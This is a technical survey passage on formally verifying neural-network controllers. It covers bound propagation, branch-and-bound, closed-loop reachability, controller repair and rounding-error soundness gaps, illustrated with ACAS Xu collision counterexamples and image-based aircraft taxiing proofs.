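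The simplest way to bound the output is to track a range of numbers for each part. If |x| ≤ 1, the first term lies between −0.5 and 0 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the correction lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Now suppose |w| ≤ 0.2. A tool that bounds the state and the correction separately adds up the largest values:

- after one step: 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7
- after two steps: 1.7 + 0.85 + 0.2 = 2.75

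The tool warns of a possible error, although the true worst-case sequence is 1, 0.7, 0.55. Each range is correct by itself, but the total of 1.7 combines a state of 1 with a correction of +0.5, which the controller applies only at −1. The tool no longer tracks that the state and the correction depend on the same x.

Verifiers preserve such correlations by writing bounds as formulas in x instead of plain numbers. The tutorial by Li and colleagues describes how alpha-beta-CROWN, a widely used verifier for neural networks, does this. Suppose a neuron's input z can be anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u. The graph of max(0, z) has a kink at zero, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines:

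- above: the line through the two ends of the graph, u(z − l)/(u − l)
- below: the line αz, for any slope α from 0 to 1

For z between −1 and 1, the upper line is 0.5z + 0.5. The verifier then works back from the output. To get an upper bound on the next state (leaving out w for the moment), it has to replace max(0, x), which counts negatively, with its lower line αx. It replaces max(0, −x), which counts positively, with its upper line 0.5 − 0.5x:

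x − 0.5αx + 0.5(0.5 − 0.5x) = (0.75 − 0.5α)x + 0.25

If α = 0, this is at most 1. If α = 1, it is at most 0.5, which is the true maximum, and adding the disturbance gives the correct 0.7. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can search for the best slope by trial and improvement. A poor choice can cause a false alarm but not a false proof.

In a deep network, the verifier replaces one layer at a time until only the input is left. This takes about as long as the backward pass used to train the network, so it is fast enough to repeat many thousands of times.

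A tool can also lose correlations between one time step and the next. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents a verifier called CLIPPER, which normally encloses the reachable states in a box after each step. A box takes little memory to store but fits badly when the set of states rotates. If a square with sides of 2 metres turns by 45 degrees, the upright box around it has sides of 2.83 metres. Turning that box by another 45 degrees gives an upright box with sides of 4 metres, although the original square would still fit into a 2-metre box. When the boxes are too loose to prove safety, CLIPPER goes back and carries formulas in terms of the starting state and the disturbances through several steps at once.

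### Splitting the problem

If the bounds are still too loose, a verifier can split the inputs into smaller ranges and bound each one separately. Suppose it used α = 0 in the example, got a bound of 1, and then split the range at zero. For x from 0 to 1, the first neuron outputs exactly x and the second exactly 0, so the next state is 0.5x and the bound drops to 0.5. The other half works the same way.

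This method is called *branch-and-bound*. The verifier discards each piece that it can prove safe and splits the others again. It stops if it finds an input that violates the property. The choice of where to split matters a lot. alpha-beta-CROWN often multiplies the width of each variable's range by the variable's influence on the bound, and splits the variable with the largest product. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once, but there can still be too many to process. For example, cutting each of 12 variables into ten parts would give a trillion pieces.

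Alpha-beta-CROWN first searches for a counterexample, since finding one would make a proof attempt pointless. It then tries a single round of bounding and splits the problem only if that fails. The result is "verified", "falsified" or, when time runs out, "unknown". An "unknown" result may mean that there is a real error or only that the bounds are too loose.

The verifier accepts only box-shaped sets of inputs, but an invariant can have any shape. Li and colleagues therefore enclose the proposed invariant in a box and use the verifier to show that every state in the box either lies outside the invariant or moves to a state inside it. The same verifier can then check both single outputs and the invariants that make a proof hold for all time.

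For a controlled vehicle, the proof must cover the laws of motion as well as the network, and these laws are usually curved. CLIPPER encloses them between flat surfaces so it can treat them like another layer of the network. It can also split the set of states in the middle of a run. In two tests with 96 pieces each, this made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states.

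### What verifiers could prove in 2026

ARCH-COMP, a competition for verification tools, has a category for systems with neural-network controllers. Akinwande and colleagues ran CLIPPER and five other tools on the category's 12 problems from 2025. Simulated runs indicated that four of the properties do not hold, so no tool could have proved them. The table gives the times for CLIPPER and CORA on the other eight. CORA was CLIPPER's closest competitor and uses more flexible shapes than boxes.

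| Problem | State variables | Controller (layers × neurons) | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| Cart with rotating weight | 4 | 3 × 100 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Simplified car | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 | 3.5 s | no proof |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
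| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | no proof | no proof |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | no proof | no proof |

CLIPPER proved six of the eight properties and CORA proved five. None of the six tools proved the remaining two. CORA was faster on the car and the robot. Their motion rotates the set of reachable states, and boxes fit rotated sets worst. Two older tools in the comparison represent each neuron as a yes-or-no variable and search through the combinations. They took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds on the car, and they could not handle eight of the 12 problems, mostly because the controllers use neurons with smooth activation functions.

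These are the CLIPPER developers' own measurements, not official competition results. Following the organisers' guidance, the developers also simplified the problems by replacing continuous motion with separate time steps. A proof for the simplified version does not rule out a collision between two steps, a weakness that Clavière and colleagues criticised in an earlier analysis of ACAS Xu. The time horizons are also short, with the 50 steps of cruise control covering five seconds of driving.

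The two robot controllers are the same size and do the same task, but CLIPPER verified the one trained to withstand disturbed inputs in an eighth of the time it took for the other, and CORA did so in less than a thirtieth. Developers can also train a network specifically to be easier to verify. Alpha-beta-CROWN's bounds change smoothly with the network's weights, so training can improve them directly. Li and colleagues report that for a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, this produced a controller that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. A team that wants a proof should therefore plan for it before training.

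### Proofs without a time limit

Cruise control must keep a car safe however long the trip is, so a proof that covers only five seconds is not enough. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) removes the time limit by dividing the proof between two kinds of tool.

*Differential dynamic logic* is a formal language for reasoning about programs that control physical motion. The notation [α] ψ means that ψ holds after every possible run of the program α. In the paper's main example, a car approaches another that drives at constant speed, and the claim to prove has this form:

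starting conditions → [(controller; motion)*] distance > 0

The star means that the two parts in brackets repeat any number of times. In each round, the controller chooses an acceleration, and the cars then move continuously for up to T seconds, following a differential equation. Proving the claim requires an invariant that holds at the start, is preserved by each round and implies that the distance is positive. A natural choice is that the car still has room to brake. If it closes in at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres. The argument is like the one about the interval from −2 to 2, but it also covers every moment between two decisions.

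The controller in this proof is a *control envelope*, a rule that defines which actions are allowed in which states, because the neural network itself would be far too large for the logic. Full braking is always allowed, but holding the speed or accelerating is allowed only under certain conditions on distance and speed. People prove the envelope safe with the theorem prover KeYmaera X or take a proven one from the literature.

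The method then turns the envelope into a formula that a network verifier can check. The formula requires the network to choose an allowed acceleration in every state inside the invariant. It relates single inputs to outputs, so the verifier does not have to follow the car through time. If the check succeeds, the envelope allows everything the network does, and the proof for the envelope applies to the network. In terms of sets, the logic shows that R lies inside the invariant, and the verifier shows that the invariant contains no member of E. The formula does not restrict what the network does in states where the cars have already collided.

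The formulas often multiply variables, as in the braking distance, but most network verifiers handle only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore break each formula into linear approximations and check the possible counterexamples exactly. Their tool can also list every region in which a network violates the rule, so developers can see where to retrain it.

This approach requires a known safe envelope, and so far these have been found mostly for well-studied problems such as following a car. It can also reject a safe network, because a choice outside the envelope is not always dangerous. The proof applies only to cars that move according to the equations, and a monitor can check whether they do during the drive.

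### Repairing a controller whose proof fails

When a proof fails, developers can retrain the network, but this may cause new errors elsewhere. They could also block the last action before the accident, but that may be too late. For example, a car about to hit an obstacle at full speed should have braked several seconds earlier.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, present ReachECO, a method that looks for the earlier mistake. It applies to controllers that divide the possible states into finitely many cells and choose one action for each cell. The procedure is:

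1. Compute the reachable states forward until one of them leads to danger.
2. Look for a different action that avoids the danger.
3. If there is none, go back one step and look for an action that keeps the system safe for one step longer. Record the states from which no action helps.
4. Combine the repairs so that each cell still has a single action, and stay as close as possible to the original controller.
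5. Resume the forward calculation from the first step that the changes affect.

The last step is necessary because a new action leads to new states, where the controller may make other errors. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends, either with a controller that has passed verification or with the answer "unknown". If it tries every available action, it finds a repair whenever the verifier could have certified one. In practice it tries only some of them, because there are too many combinations.

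In a cruise-control test, the method repaired all five controllers and proved that they would stay safe indefinitely, because the reachable sets stopped growing. The repaired controllers also performed their task better, scoring 3,861 on average instead of 2,434. On a smaller version of the problem, recording hopeless states cut the average repair time from 163 to 29 seconds. When the developers supplied the exact set of hopeless states, the repair took 3 seconds.

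In a test with a simulated car, 1,000 trial runs produced no unsafe behaviour, but the proof failed. ReachECO changed the action in 39 cells, and after 42 seconds it had a controller that passed. The trial runs almost never visited several of those cells. Kresse and colleagues say that the cells may have contained rare errors that the trials missed, or that the verifier's bounds may have been too loose. The changes allow a proof in either case, and with only 39 cells changed, any unnecessary changes do little harm.

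### Why a proof may be impossible or wrong

A *hybrid system*, such as a thermostat that turns a heater on and off, combines continuous change with sudden switches. Kresse and colleagues cite a 1995 result by their co-author Thomas Henzinger and others that reachability is *undecidable* for sufficiently general hybrid systems, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every such system. A sound verifier must therefore leave some safe systems unproved, however fast computers become. Proofs are still possible for particular systems. According to Teuber and colleagues, once somebody has supplied an envelope and an invariant, the remaining question about a ReLU network is decidable. But no general method can exist for finding the invariant.

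In practice, size is the more pressing limit. The largest controller in the ARCH-COMP problems has 512 neurons, and none of the systems has more than 12 state variables. The laws of motion can be a bigger obstacle than the network. They caused most of the looseness in CLIPPER's first pass over the car problem, where only 7 of the 500 neurons had inputs that could be either positive or negative, and the other 493 needed no approximation. A verifier that handles larger networks might therefore be unable to prove anything about more complicated vehicles. Kresse and colleagues also consider handling systems with more variables the most important challenge for their method.

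Even a finished proof can be wrong because computers round numbers. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. So (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 is 0, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 is 1. The sum inside a neuron can therefore depend on the order in which the hardware adds the terms. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic analyses a slightly different network from the one that runs.

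In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that rounding errors can make a verifier wrong. They found inputs that changed a network's answer after a verifier had declared such a change impossible, and they built networks that made another verifier give wrong results. In 2025, Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that careful rounding inside the verifier does not solve the problem, because a verifier can correctly bound the exact output and still be wrong about the output on a particular machine. They built networks that behave differently depending on the order or precision of the machine's arithmetic, and every verifier they tested was wrong about these networks.

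Those networks took deliberate effort to build, so the danger is greatest when a network comes from a supplier the user doesn't trust. For other networks, the danger depends largely on the proof's margin. If a proof shows that a car stops two metres before an obstacle, a rounding error in the seventh digit is harmless. But the interval from −2 to 2 in the example has no margin, because the worst case is exactly 2, so even the smallest error in the wrong direction would invalidate the proof.

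The newer tools have not removed this gap. The soundness theorems for CLIPPER and alpha-beta-CROWN are about real numbers, but the programs run on graphics processors that round. In the CLIPPER comparison, one competing tool analysed converted copies of the networks, which Akinwande and colleagues had checked against their own versions only to within 0.0001. The controllers that ReachECO repairs avoid part of the problem because they run as circuits of yes-or-no operations, so the verifier can analyse the exact function the hardware computes. The vehicle's motion still involves real numbers, so the verifier has to round its bounds on that motion outwards to keep the proof valid.

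## What happened when this was tried on aircraft collision avoidance?

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the most closely studied case of an unsound component that engineers wanted to use for real. The system watches for another aircraft, the intruder, and advises its own aircraft when to turn. It gives new advice every second, based on seven inputs:

- the distance to the intruder
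- the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The system can issue five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means that no turn is necessary. The others are a weak left or right turn, at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn, at 3 degrees per second. Even a strong turn takes 30 seconds to change the heading by 90 degrees, so the system has to act long before the aircraft meet.

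### From tables to networks

The designers worked out the advice in advance, using a program that scored every advisory in each situation by weighing the risk of a collision against the nuisance of needless alerts. Julian, Lopez and colleagues report in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the full set of scores took up hundreds of gigabytes, so the designers removed entries where the scores change smoothly. This made the table 180 times smaller, but it still held 600 million scores for 120 million situations and took up over 2 GB. For a situation between two entries, the system can use the nearest one, so the table, which is the "exact" component here, is already an approximation.

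To save memory, Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the scores with about 600,000 numbers, or 2.4 MB. In their tests, the network took 0.32 milliseconds, about 100 times as long as a table lookup. Developers later replaced it with 45 small networks to make it faster, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each has 300 neurons, and together they take up less than 3 MB.

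Ordinary training makes the scores accurate on average, but a small error can still swap the ranking of two advisories with similar scores. Julian and colleagues therefore penalised errors more heavily if they could change which advisory ranked best. This raised the network's agreement with the table from 72–74% to 90–94% in situations that call for a turn. Over all situations, the network's best advisory differed from the table's in 2.07%. The network is therefore unsound if its specification is to give the same advice as the table, but this left open whether its errors could lead to a collision.

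### What Reluplex proved

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier that could prove statements about single outputs of the 45 networks. Fixing whether each ReLU neuron passes its input on or outputs 0 reduces a network to linear equations, which the simplex method can handle. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number.

Reluplex postpones these decisions. It lets a neuron's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, then repairs such inconsistencies one by one. It splits a neuron into its two cases only after repairing that neuron five times. After it had split about 10% of the neurons, the rest often needed no splitting.

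Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, each for a stated range of distances, angles and speeds. Five of them show the variety of results:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds for all |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | holds |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer in the time allowed |
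| Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | fails |
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | fails for 35 |

The 35 failures were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. In those cases, the property was wrong. The failure after "weak left" was a real discrepancy with the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

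All ten are open-loop properties, and the first one in the table shows that a network can satisfy such a property without preventing a collision. It covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, with the aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. Head-on, they approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or faster, so even from 1,800 feet they come within 500 feet of each other in about 0.7 seconds. In that time, a strong turn changes the heading by only 2 degrees, too little for any advice to prevent the collision. The network would have had to order a turn many seconds earlier and then not reverse it. Katz and colleagues left for future work the question of whether the networks' advice prevents collisions.

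### A closed-loop proof for a simplified system

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) examined this question in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. Some of the real systems were not public, so they built an imitation called HorizontalCAS. They used 40 networks with 125 neurons each, which matched the researchers' own table in 97.9% of situations. They fixed the aircraft's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185, or about 118 and 110 knots.

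The analysis divided all possible encounters into 74.1 million cells. For each cell, a network verifier determined which advisories the networks might give anywhere inside it. This took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time. A second program then calculated forward in one-second steps, assuming that the system could give any of a cell's possible advisories at any point in the cell. At each step, it also added new intruders at the edge of the sensors' range.

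The set of reachable cells contained no collisions, and it stopped changing 115 seconds after the aircraft lost vertical separation. It was therefore an inductive invariant, so the proof holds for any length of flight. The aircraft always stay at least 1,046 feet apart.

This result requires the intruder to fly straight and the aircraft to turn at exactly the advised rate. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed slightly different turn rates, the proof failed. They could allow deviations of 0.2 degrees per second after retraining the networks to give alerts more readily, but this made alerts more frequent. The proof also failed when both aircraft flew at the same speed, and when the measured position could be wrong by 5% of the distance.

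These failures may be false alarms, but the sensor-error case revealed a plausible way for the system to fail. In many cells, the networks could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn whatever the previous advisory was, so they might keep alternating until the aircraft met. Similarly, in VerticalCAS, a companion system that advises climbs and descents, the networks could keep reversing their advice if the pilot reacted up to three seconds late. Julian and Kochenderfer solved this with a rule outside the networks that blocks a second reversal.

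Clavière and colleagues analysed the actual ACAS Xu networks a year later, at fixed speeds of 700 and 600 feet per second and with the intruder first detected at 8,000 feet. Their method covers every moment between two advisories. After about 12 days of computing, it had proved 90.3% of the starting states safe, but only around 75% of those with the intruder approaching from the front left or front right. It did not determine whether the remaining starting states were safe.

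### Collisions in the original networks

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, settled the question for the full range of conditions the networks were trained for. The aircraft's own speed can be 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder's 0 to 1,200. The intruder can come from any direction, and the system starts to give advice when the two aircraft are 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart.

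They made assumptions that favour the system:

- the intruder flies straight at constant speed
- the aircraft also keeps a constant speed
- it follows each advisory exactly and at once
- its turns are ideal, at exactly 1.5 or 3 degrees per second
- the sensors make no errors

Such assumptions weaken a proof of safety, but they strengthen a counterexample. A more realistic model would allow the intruder to manoeuvre and the sensors to err, but it would still include the cases where the intruder flies straight and the sensors are right. Any collision that is possible under the simpler assumptions therefore remains possible in the more realistic model.

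The analysis relies on rounding the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before a network runs, at first with spacings of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The network then receives only finitely many inputs, and the program runs it once to find its output for a whole grid cell. The program therefore doesn't need to bound the output of any neuron, and the network's size and design hardly matter. The added rounding makes the controller slightly different from the original, and Bak and Tran call the result the *quantized* system.

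They then searched backward from the collisions:

1. Divide all possible collisions into pieces. With the first grid, there are 4 areas of position, 11 ranges of own speed, 12 of intruder speed, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories and 2 cases for vertical motion, which makes 1,267,200 pieces.
2. For each piece, calculate exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the rounded states in that earlier set, and keep only those in which they would have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
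4. Repeat until no earlier states are left, which means that the collision cannot happen, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which means that it can.

When the search found a collision, Bak and Tran replayed the encounter with the original networks and without rounding. If the aircraft no longer collided, they made the grid finer and searched again. They prove that this procedure ends either with a proof that a quantized system is safe or with a collision in the original system.

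Finding a collision in the original system usually took less than a minute. In one case, a fast intruder comes into range and the networks immediately issue a turn advisory, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. The designers could perhaps fix this by extending the range or adding an advisory that forbids turning.

In another, more worrying case, the intruder approaches from behind and the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path. The networks still command a turn, which takes the aircraft back into that path. Without the system, there would have been no collision. Bak and Tran point out that such systems are usually measured by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without them over many simulated encounters. This can hide cases like this one, because a system that prevents many collisions and causes a few still gets a good score.

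Bak and Tran consider a jump in one of the networks' inputs a strong candidate for the root cause of a third collision, which happened after 159 seconds. The networks receive the intruder's direction as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees, so when the intruder is directly behind, a small movement can make the angle jump from one end of the range to the other. When it jumped, a few seconds before the collision, the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn.

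If "no collisions" is the specification, the reachability premise is therefore false for these networks in the conditions they were built for.

### A proof for very fast aircraft

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to make the premise hold by restricting the aircraft's own speed. Using a finer grid, they proved that the quantized system avoids all collisions at speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and they found a collision with the original networks at 964.1 feet per second.

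The proof doesn't show that the original networks are safe above 1,000 feet per second. Near the border between two advisories, rounding a position by 100 feet can change the result, so the original networks may advise a left turn where the quantized system advises a right turn. An operator could avoid this by flying with the quantized system. It behaves like a large lookup table, which Bak and Tran suggest could make it attractive for certification, usually with a small loss of performance.

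Even then, the proof could miss a collision because it checks the distance between the aircraft only once per second. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

The bigger problem is that few, if any, aircraft fly fast enough to meet the premise. A speed of 1,000 feet per second is about 592 knots, slightly faster than sound at the heights where airliners cruise. NASA's Ikhana, which flew with ACAS Xu in tests, is a version of the propeller-driven Predator B and reaches roughly 240 knots. The much larger, jet-powered Global Hawk flies at a little over 300. Some military target drones may be fast enough, but even they must fly slower just after take-off. Most operators who relied on this proof could never use the system, and the rest would have to switch it off for part of every flight.

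Safety can also be proved for slower aircraft if the premise fixes both speeds. Using Julian and Kochenderfer's speeds, 200 feet per second for the operator's own aircraft and 185 for the intruder, Bak and Tran took 60.6 seconds to prove a quantized version of the real networks safe. But operators control only their own aircraft's speed, so nobody can guarantee that every intruder will fly at 185 feet per second. Assuming only that intruders are slow did not work either, since the collision after 159 seconds involved an intruder flying at just 390.1 feet per second.

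### Disagreement with the table and danger in flight

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, April 2026) compared five of the 45 networks directly with the entries of the lookup tables. The results were much worse than the early figures had suggested. The networks matched 92% to 99% of the "clear of conflict" entries, but only 57% to 70% of the entries that advise a turn. An average over all situations hides this weakness, because most of them require no turn.

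Part of the mismatch may come from a change in the tables. Boniol and colleagues used five tables with nearly 90 million situations each, while Julian and colleagues' table had 120 million in total. If the networks were trained on an older version, some of the disagreements are differences between the versions rather than copying errors. The comparison also left out 40 of the networks.

These percentages measure how often a network gives the same advice as the table, not how often aircraft collide. A turn that starts a second early counts as a disagreement but may be harmless or even better. Julian and colleagues found such a case when they simulated 1.5 million encounters with their single network. Both systems advised a left turn, but the network advised it sooner, and its aircraft passed safely in front of the intruder. The aircraft that followed the table turned too late and came within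 the collision limit. Across all encounters, weighted by likelihood, the probability of a near-collision was 1.27 in 10,000 with the network and 1.55 in 10,000 with the table.

This makes it hard to argue that a network is dangerous just because it departs from the table. But the simulations can't show that the network is safe either. They concentrated on near misses, and an average can improve even if a few encounters become fatal, as with the intruder from behind.

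Bak and Tran found that aircraft can collide while following the networks, but the table might not have prevented those collisions either. The table's designers weighed the risk of collisions against needless alerts, so it was never meant to rule out every collision. In some of these encounters, the networks may have copied the table faithfully.

Boniol and colleagues also checked the tables against the ten Reluplex properties, which researchers had considered sensible rules, and found that four failed on at least one table. One of the four requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. It holds if the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", the case Katz and colleagues had tested, but not always if the aircraft was already turning right. Boniol and colleagues therefore ask whether the tables or the rules should count as the correct behaviour, and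 until that is decided, the networks have no agreed error set.

### Exact compression

Boniol and colleagues also saved memory without approximation by storing the tables as *binary decision diagrams*, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose the rule is to turn if the intruder is close and is also either fast or straight ahead. The first question can be whether the intruder is close. If it isn't, the answer is "no turn", and the other two questions are skipped. When different paths lead to the same remaining questions, the diagram stores those questions only once.

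For ACAS Xu, the questions concern the 30 binary digits that identify a situation in one table. Neighbouring situations usually have the same advisory, so large parts of the diagram can be shared. The researchers numbered the values so that neighbours differ in only one digit, which increases the sharing. Putting the questions in a better order also reduced one table's diagram from about 902,000 nodes to 484,000.

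Each of the five tables takes 944 MB, and the diagram that replaces it takes 1.8 to 2.8 MB. Together, the diagrams need about 12 MB, compared with less than 3 MB for the networks. Boniol and colleagues checked the generated program against every entry in the tables and found no differences. On a desktop computer, an answer took 0.45 microseconds on average with a diagram, 1.58 with a network and 123 with a table. The diagrams were also much faster than the networks on average on four small embedded boards. For a device with 12 MB to spare, these results remove the main reason for accepting the networks' errors.

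The diagrams store only the best advisory, not the scores ACAS Xu needs to avoid several intruders at once, so the exact replacement so far works only for encounters with a single intruder. The networks do approximate the scores. Boniol and colleagues estimate that adding the scores to the diagrams would take about 15 more binary digits and make the diagrams substantially larger.

An exact copy also preserves any bad advice in the tables, so it needs its own closed-loop check. Bak and Tran's backward search should work here, because it only has to run the controller, and the tables already round their inputs to a grid.

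## What if the inputs are images or text?

ACAS Xu receives seven numbers, so engineers can describe its inputs with ranges and equations of motion. They can't do this for images or text, because no equation describes what a camera can produce or what a user can send.

Researchers have studied the camera problem largely on one task, steering an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. Boeing's experimental TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's position from a camera on its wing. Most of the proofs below concern a smaller network for the same job, which takes an image of 8 × 16 grey pixels. With 256 shades per pixel, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible images, and almost all of them look like static. The network may respond absurdly to static, but that is harmless if the camera never produces any. To prove that it never does, an engineer would have to define which images are views of a runway, in any light and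 with any pattern of skid marks.

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, describe the same difficulty for cars. The requirement "every image of a car five metres ahead leads to an estimate of five metres" doesn't define the set of images it covers, because an image also depends on the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road. For simple scenes, the geometry of a perspective camera can help. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) uses it to relate an aircraft's position during landing to the image its controller receives. Cai and colleagues consider such camera models unsuitable for complicated scenes.

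### Verifying the controller with an image generator

Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with a second neural network. Their aircraft, a Cessna, taxis at 5 metres per second. Its state consists of its distance p from the centreline in metres and its heading error θ in degrees. The controller's network estimates both from the image, and a fixed rule sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

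The method has five steps:

1. Collect images from a flight simulator, each with its true p and θ. Katz and colleagues used 10,000.
2. Train a generator that turns p, θ and two extra numbers into an image. The extra numbers account for differences between images with the same p and θ, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.
3. Connect the generator's output to the controller's input. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128.
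4. Divide the values of p and θ into 128 × 128 cells. For each cell, use a verifier to bound the steering angle over all states in the cell and all values of the extra numbers.
5. Use these bounds to compute which cells the aircraft can reach next, and repeat.

The result covers most of the runway, which extends 10 metres to each side of the centreline. The aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position if its heading error is reasonably small. If it starts with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, the reachable set shrinks towards the centre and stops changing after 16 seconds, so the proof holds for all later times.

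The network's estimates are noisy even on ordinary images, but the proof shows that the resulting steering is still good enough. In the terms used for ACAS Xu, it shows that errors are harmless rather than unreachable. The property is also fairly loose. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet was to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

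### Real images that the generator misses

The proof applies to a real aircraft only if the generator can produce every image that the aircraft's camera takes. Nobody has proved this, and taken literally it is almost certainly false, because a real image will hardly ever match a generated one in every pixel.

Katz and colleagues therefore measured how close G comes to the simulator's images, using a verifier to find the nearest image in G to each training image. They found that one generator had learned to draw only the gaps between the centreline dashes, so a proof based on it would have omitted a large part of what the camera sees. The generator they chose came much closer to the training images.

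But the controller may react differently to two images even when the distance between them is small. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, had already searched for likely sequences of image disturbances that make a taxiing controller fail. Katz and colleagues, who use the same controller, report that this search found noise that could steer the aircraft off the runway. So the controller is safe on every generated image but can fail on images with added noise.

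The training images also came from a single 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day for later work. If the generator produces no images of rain and the images used to test it include none, the test cannot reveal the gap. An operator could add a detector for unfamiliar images, but would need to show separately that the detector is reliable.

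The edge of G is also partly a choice. After their first verification results, Katz and colleagues noticed that the generator often produced flawed images when the extra numbers were near the ends of their range, so they cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8. This is reasonable, since the flaws came from the generator and the match with the training images barely changed, but it means that they adjusted the assumed inputs after seeing the verifier's results.

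### Later proofs with generated images

Later researchers mostly improved the calculation. Cai and colleagues kept the taxiing generator, so their proof covers the same images, but they tracked how the steering depends on the state and analysed two control steps at once. This tightened the final reachable set to 240 cells, compared with 661 under the older method.

They also found that a controller that acts more often can be harder to verify. In their second test, a car brakes for a stopped vehicle. The method rounds the reachable set up to whole cells after each calculation. Even if the car moves only a small part of a cell per step, rounding adds the next cell, so the car's computed position keeps advancing however slowly the real car moves. At 20 decisions per second, the method left 38.7% of the starting cells undecided. At 5 per second, it left 3.5% undecided, although the car braked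 slightly worse.

In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) measured the same effect on the taxiing aircraft. A conventional analysis verified 90% of the cells when the controller made one decision per second, 76% at ten per second and none at a hundred. They then treated the controller as acting continuously, replacing the network in each cell with a straight-line formula plus a margin for error, and verified 83–84%. But for about 80% of the cells, existing tools could not confirm that the margin was large enough, so this is not yet a full proof even for the generated images.

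The newest work, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), also changes the generator. It gives the generator's extra inputs a physical meaning, such as the lighting, so an engineer can compare the range the proof covers with the conditions in the operational design domain. On held-out taxiing images, even its smallest generator was more accurate than the one in Katz and colleagues' proof, although that one has over four times as many parameters.

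They ran the verification only on the braking car. With the older grey-image generator, they decided all 10,000 cells, finding 6,536 safe and 3,464 unsafe, which took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. But that generator gets the average brightness right and loses the structure of the scene, so the results cover every cell but only for poor images. With their own colour generator and a simpler perception network than the original benchmark's, they decided just over 80% of the cells.

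Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their generator on simulated images, and they state that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera. The calculation has become far more powerful over five years, but the link to the real camera still depends on measurement.

### The weakest assumption about the network's output

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, ask which outputs the network may give without endangering the aircraft, so they don't have to model images. Their case study is a 24-layer version of TaxiNet, but its size doesn't matter because the analysis leaves the network out.

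One approach divides the system into a part that can be modelled, containing the controller and the aircraft's motion, and a part that can't, containing the camera and the network. It then computes the *weakest assumption*, which permits every sequence of network outputs that keeps the aircraft safe and no others. In an assume-guarantee contract, this is the minimum requirement on the network.

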